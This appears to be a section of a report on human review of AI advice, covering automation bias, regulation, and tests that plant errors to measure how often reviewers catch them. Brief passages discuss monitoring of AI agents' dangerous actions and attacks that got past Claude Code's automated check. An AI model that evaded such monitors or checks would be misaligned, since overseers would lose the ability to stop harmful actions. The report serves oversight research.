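The American exemption and Article 14 both rely on professionals often reviewing advice when they are able to. But only one of 20 physicians corrected all four errors in the simulated patient messages, and explanations have often made people accept wrong answers more readily. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The FDA comes closest when it notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the fourth condition.

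In its treatment of urgent decisions, the FDA recognises that people need time to review advice, but routine work can also leave too little time. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and takes three minutes to review the basis for the tool's advice each time, the reviews take an hour. If the tool is wrong in one of every 20 cases, the doctor spends that hour looking for one error. Many doctors will sensibly use the hour for something else, even though none of the decisions is urgent.

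Regulators still have reasons to rely on review. The FDA must apply Congress's test, which concerns the software's intended purpose rather than how doctors use it. The agency argues that professionals with enough time and information can use their own judgment, and it excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because they leave too little time. Companies can also argue that the exemption lets useful tools reach doctors sooner. Showing the basis for a recommendation is useful even if doctors seldom read it, because a doctor who suspects an error can find the problem and a hospital can investigate a pattern of errors.

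The EU treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. If a doctor in Europe accepts a suggestion without reading the basis for it, the company has still had to meet those requirements. In the United States, an exempt tool's accuracy may not have been checked by anyone outside the company. The American exemption therefore relies more on the assumption that doctors will review the advice.

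Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can put a reminder on the screen, but the hospital using the system decides how many patients a doctor sees in a day.

Compliance is also hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Technical standards could settle this, but they have been delayed, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

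Some critics would rely less on the individual reviewer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* supports Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight, in which an organisation has to justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review. A hospital could adopt part of this idea by comparing its doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI diagnostic tool before buying it. If the doctors accept most of the tool's wrong suggestions, the hospital should ask for a different design or not buy it, even if its interface meets every legal requirement.

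## Testing with users before release and monitoring afterwards

Testers measure how often reviewers catch AI mistakes by inserting known mistakes, called *planted errors*, into the AI's output. A hospital, for example, can show its doctors some wrong suggestions and count how many they accept. Benchmarks and simulated patients are poor substitutes for testing with real users, since neither reliably predicted how well people did with medical chatbots.

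### Setting up the test

Suppose a hospital wants to test a tool that drafts clinicians' replies to patients. It could follow six steps:

1. Recruit clinicians who will use the tool, and give them the records, reference sites and time they have at work.
2. Collect real patient messages, remove the names, and have specialists agree on what each reply must say.
3. Prepare two versions of each draft, one correct and one with a planted error, and choose at random which version each clinician sees.
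4. Ask other clinicians to answer the same messages without drafts, and score the AI's ordinary drafts unedited.
5. Record every reply, and the full time from opening the message to sending the answer.
6. Decide before seeing any results how many serious errors would be too many.

The two versions make the comparison fair. If all the faulty drafts answered difficult messages, the testers couldn't tell whether clinicians had overlooked the errors or just found the messages hard.

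The test needs correct drafts as well as drafts with planted errors, because a clinician who threw away every draft would catch every error. Testers should count how many correct drafts clinicians discard or make worse. Suppose clinicians fix 40% of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 2% of the correct ones. If the AI gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong, clinicians fix 20 and spoil 19, leaving 49 wrong. If it gets 200 wrong, they fix 80 and spoil 16, leaving 136 wrong. Testers usually plant errors more often than the AI makes them, so they need to redo this calculation with the AI's real error rate.

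The group without drafts helps to show why clinicians miss problems. If clinicians recognise a possible blood clot when they write their own replies but overlook it when given a draft, the draft is misleading them and a better interface may help. If they miss it either way, a fixed rule or a specialist is more likely to help.

The AI's accuracy may change after release, so testing it during one good week is not enough. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used AI predictions to judge how likely patients were to need urgent care. The researchers recommend testing people and software together, including cases where the software performs well, moderately or badly.

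### Choosing which errors to plant

Planted errors should differ in severity and in what a reviewer must do to find them.

| Planted error | Severity | What catching it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A dose ten times too high | Serious | Noticing the number, or comparing it with the prescription |
| No advice to seek urgent care for a swollen, painful calf | Serious | Thinking of a blood clot, since nothing in the draft is false |
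| A medicine that the patient stopped last year | Moderate | Opening the record |
| The wrong opening hours for the clinic | Minor | Looking them up |

The testers should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately. If the test includes equal numbers of four kinds, an overall catch rate of 75% could mean that clinicians found every error except the missing warnings about blood clots.

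The most realistic errors for testing whether users notice mistakes are those the AI made in an earlier trial. It is quicker to prompt a model to produce false answers. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, prompted GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer to a medical exam question. It attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve, when the correct cause was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so it is worth including both.

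Testing users only on obvious errors overstates how well they catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, failed a visible check, or contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

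### Rare errors and long sessions

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes this "prevalence effect" in people who label data for signs of fraud, defects or disease. Microsoft likewise warns its product teams that rare AI mistakes may be harder to detect. In many of the experiments on reliance, the AI was wrong half the time, which probably kept participants more alert than a good product would.

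Session length also affects how well users check outputs. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers caught far fewer of them late in a session than at the start. A test of ten prompts would have missed this decline. The European Union lets airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over a session. Designers should therefore measure the decline in their own product.

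Realistic tests take many hours of reviewing. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a test with 60 planted errors needs 1,200 drafts, or 20 hours of work at one minute per draft. Sixty clinicians could each review 20 drafts in 20 minutes and see one error, but the sessions would be too short for them to get bored. If each clinician instead reviewed 60 drafts over an hour, with one error placed at random in each third of the session, the hospital would have 60 errors from each third to compare.

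If an error occurs once in 10,000 drafts, it is too expensive to test with enough drafts for it to appear at its normal rate. Testers have to plant errors more often than they normally occur, and assume that users would probably catch a smaller share of them in real use.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 planted errors in a test. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%. If they miss a share $m$ of errors, and each catch is independent of the others, their chance of catching all $n$ is $(1-m)^n$. With a miss rate of 5%, this is

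$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.05,$$

so about one test in twenty would produce a perfect score anyway. The *rule of three* gives the general result: after $n$ catches and no misses, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is roughly $3/n$. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 errors without a miss.

The rule overstates what a test shows if a few people supply all the results. If four in five reviewers catch every error and the rest never read the drafts and catch none, the true miss rate is 20%. When three reviewers are each given 20 errors, there is a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) that all three are careful and catch all 60. With 60 reviewers and one error each, a perfect score is almost impossible. Measuring how much reviewers differ therefore requires more people, although giving each person more errors can show how their attention changes during a session.

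The errors in a test can also be too alike. If all sixty errors are wrong doses, the test shows how well reviewers check doses but gives very little evidence of whether they would notice a missing warning.

### Why a well-liked system can still fail

Questionnaires take less effort than tests with planted errors, but a system can score well on them without anyone knowing whether its output is right. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested CoSLR, which helps researchers produce literature reviews. AI agents draft the research questions, search terms and final report, and the researcher must approve the work at three checkpoints. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers with software engineering backgrounds, used it for about 15 minutes and then rated it.

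Respondents rated the tool's usability 3.78 out of 5 on average, and 71% found it more efficient than their usual methods. Their trust in its summaries and reports without additional human checking averaged 3.02, but most respondents were not neutral, as 22 (35%) answered 4 or 5 and 19 (30%) answered 1 or 2.

We can't tell from these ratings whether the 22 participants relied too heavily on CoSLR, because Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate its reports were or whether participants checked them. If the reports were excellent, high trust was reasonable. But if CoSLR had misreported a paper, participants who never opened that paper would have had no reason to lower their ratings. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three checkpoints.

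Expected time savings are also weak evidence. People who expected to save more time tended to trust unchecked output more (a correlation of 0.30), but nobody completed a full review, so both answers were first impressions. The checkpoints didn't show whether people had checked the output, because each required only one confirmation. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more at the riskiest stages, such as having researchers open a cited source before they approve the final synthesis.

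Satisfaction is still worth measuring because people abandon tools they dislike. Microsoft's guidance includes it with accuracy and time as measures for testing sources and explanations. Confidence ratings can also help if the testers know the right answers. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* recommends asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output, and treating high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency.

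### Behaviour that accompanies overreliance

People's on-screen behaviour might reveal more than their own accounts of it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, most of them young adults, as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

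The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and to defend them if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors that remained in each person's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's scores with and without the chatbot. Software then divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low.

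| Task | Behaviour with high overreliance | Behaviour with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three pastes a minute, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Article and trip | No distinctive pattern at the start | Reading the task carefully before using the chatbot |
| Ranking | Returning to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking the items independently |
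| Article | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small changes to particular words and sentences |
| Ranking | A long pause, then follow-up questions to the chatbot, then acceptance | No distinctive pattern |

The last row is the most useful for designers, although it is based on only nine people. They seemed to doubt the chatbot's answer, but they raised those doubts with the chatbot itself. One participant disagreed with its ranking, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". A product that counted follow-up questions as checking would have classed this person as careful. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who similarly said that a long exchange can consist of little more than "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

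None of these patterns can yet be used as a warning of overreliance. Of 54 stable groups of behaviour, only 18 had clearly high or low overreliance, and the patterns differed between tasks. Liu and colleagues say that they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that the time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour. Every conversation with the chatbot also contained planted errors. If the chatbot's answers had been right, pasting them quickly would have been efficient, and the recordings might have looked the same.

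Liu and colleagues propose using the patterns to trigger unobtrusive cues, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly. This seems reasonable because a false alarm would only slightly inconvenience the user, but they have not tested it.

### What live records can show

Testing before release can't cover everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Products in use produce plenty of data, but most of it is ambiguous.

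Rejections are an example. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 approval requests, five of them for dangerous actions, and catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. On average the reviewer stops

$$5\times 0.136=0.68$$

of the five. There is a 48% chance that they stop none at all. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission requests, which would be 30 in 1,000. Those 30 could include all five dangerous actions or none of them. A perfect reviewer who refused only the five would have a rejection rate of 0.5%, and would appear less vigilant than someone who refused 30 harmless actions.

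An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. That conclusion holds only if the operator has seen enough actions. If five in every 1,000 actions are dangerous, there is about a 61% chance that a run of 100 contains none to override.

| Live signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
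|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Which outputs users disagree with | Whether they disagree with the wrong ones |
| Edits | Which parts users keep changing | Whether they checked the parts they left alone |
| Opened sources | Who had a chance to compare the answer with its source | Whether they read the relevant passage or understood it |
| Time on screen | That a five-second approval of a long draft involved no real reading | That a five-minute one did |
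| Later outcomes | Which accepted outputs turned out to be wrong | Errors that nobody has discovered |

Later outcomes come closest to measuring what designers want to know. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record for AI-generated research and development work that would suit other fields. For each output, a company would note whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found and when. It would then report the results by severity. If a hospital finds most serious errors only after patients have acted on the replies, its review step is failing, even if clinicians edit many drafts.

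The hospital can ask independent clinicians to recheck a random sample of approved replies to find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If they found no serious errors in 300 replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors would be about 1%, by the rule of three.

Where software decides which cases people see, the hospital also has to count the cases that never reach them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring detection from end to end. Suppose an automated monitor covers 95% of an agent's actions and flags 80% of the dangerous ones it sees, and reviewers stop half of those. Together they stop 38% of the dangerous actions, though measuring the reviewers alone would give 50%. Even leading AI companies have done little of this. According to the same paper, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the human review step in its monitoring, and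 OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports have long monitored screeners by planting fake threats in their live work. X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners know about this monitoring. When they report a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image.

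In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more planted items also caught more of the real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. But the detection rate was lower for the real items, at 79%, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. Scores on planted errors are therefore better for comparing periods or interfaces than for estimating how many real errors users miss.

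A minimally reliable score required roughly 100 images per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher level of reliability for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took an average of 214 images. As screeners improved, or began to recognise the images, the scores became less effective at distinguishing between them. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

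Hunter and colleagues suggest a much lower rate for doctors who review AI-drafted emails, about one planted error per thousand drafts. A clinician who reviews 20 drafts a day would meet about four a year, so reaching 100 would take more than 20 years. That is too few to judge individuals fairly, but a hospital with 200 such clinicians would collect almost 900 results a year, enough to judge the interface. It could share the results anonymously with the whole team, as American Banker recommends.

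The planted error must never leave the review screen. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran a dangerous command. A patient portal could similarly keep the real draft and block the faulty one from being sent. Whatever the clinician decides, the portal should immediately reveal the planted error and ask them to review the real draft. The hospital should exclude urgent messages and let clinicians suspend the exercise when they are under pressure.

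For some uses, planting errors in a live system is too dangerous. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command, where they would plant errors only in a separate training environment. The same restriction makes sense for chatbots that advise patients directly, because no one else reviews a false answer before it reaches a patient who might act on it. Developers can run the test with volunteers who are given fictional symptoms instead.

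Planted errors can also do harm without reaching a patient. Staff may become anxious or start to distrust good advice, so Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each exercise. Airport screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted item. The hospital should also track how often clinicians reject correct drafts, to detect excessive suspicion.

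### When to redesign or withdraw

When someone misses a planted error, Hunter and colleagues propose a warning, then training. If the problem is widespread, they propose adding safeguards to the decision, or removing the AI altogether if it regularly makes dangerous mistakes that staff fail to notice. Starting with a warning makes sense when one person slips, but if most reviewers miss the same error, the hospital should start with the design.

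| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| People catch an error alone but miss it with the AI | The AI's answer anchors them | Ask for their own view first, or show the evidence that conflicts with the answer |
| People miss it with or without the AI | They lack the knowledge or information | Use an automatic check, or send the case to a specialist |
| People catch errors but reject many correct outputs | Warnings are too frequent or too vague | Warn only about doubtful outputs |
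| The catch rate falls during a session | Fatigue or habit | Shorten sessions and remove unnecessary prompts |

Withdrawal depends on what would happen without the AI. Let $e$ be the rate of serious errors in its drafts, $m$ the share that reviewers miss, and $u$ the rate of serious errors in replies that clinicians write themselves. If reviewers introduce no new errors, the tool makes replies more dangerous when

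$$e\,m>u.$$

Suppose 5 drafts in 1,000 contain a serious error and clinicians miss 60% of them, so 3 reach patients. If clinicians make 2 such errors per 1,000 when they write unaided, the hospital should pause the tool or restrict it to messages it handles more safely. To restore full use, the designers would have to reduce the miss rate below 40% or make the drafts more accurate.

Detecting this difference from outcomes would be slow, because the hospital would need about 39,000 replies of each kind for an 80% chance of distinguishing 3 errors per 1,000 from 2. It can measure the miss rate with a few hundred planted errors and estimate how often the AI goes wrong by auditing unedited drafts. If an agent has deleted patient records or a reply has contributed to a serious injury, the hospital should stop the feature involved while it investigates, without waiting for either measurement.

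A redesigned product should be tested on errors its designers haven't seen, because they may have fixed only the examples in the last test. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Claude Code's automated check, Anthropic strengthened the check and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept back. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Redesigning an interface can likewise fix one weakness and create another, so the new test should also include some errors that users caught before.

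A hospital can withdraw a tool quickly only if its staff can still do the work without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise unaided, and that organisations measure how many planted faults the reviewers catch during this practice.
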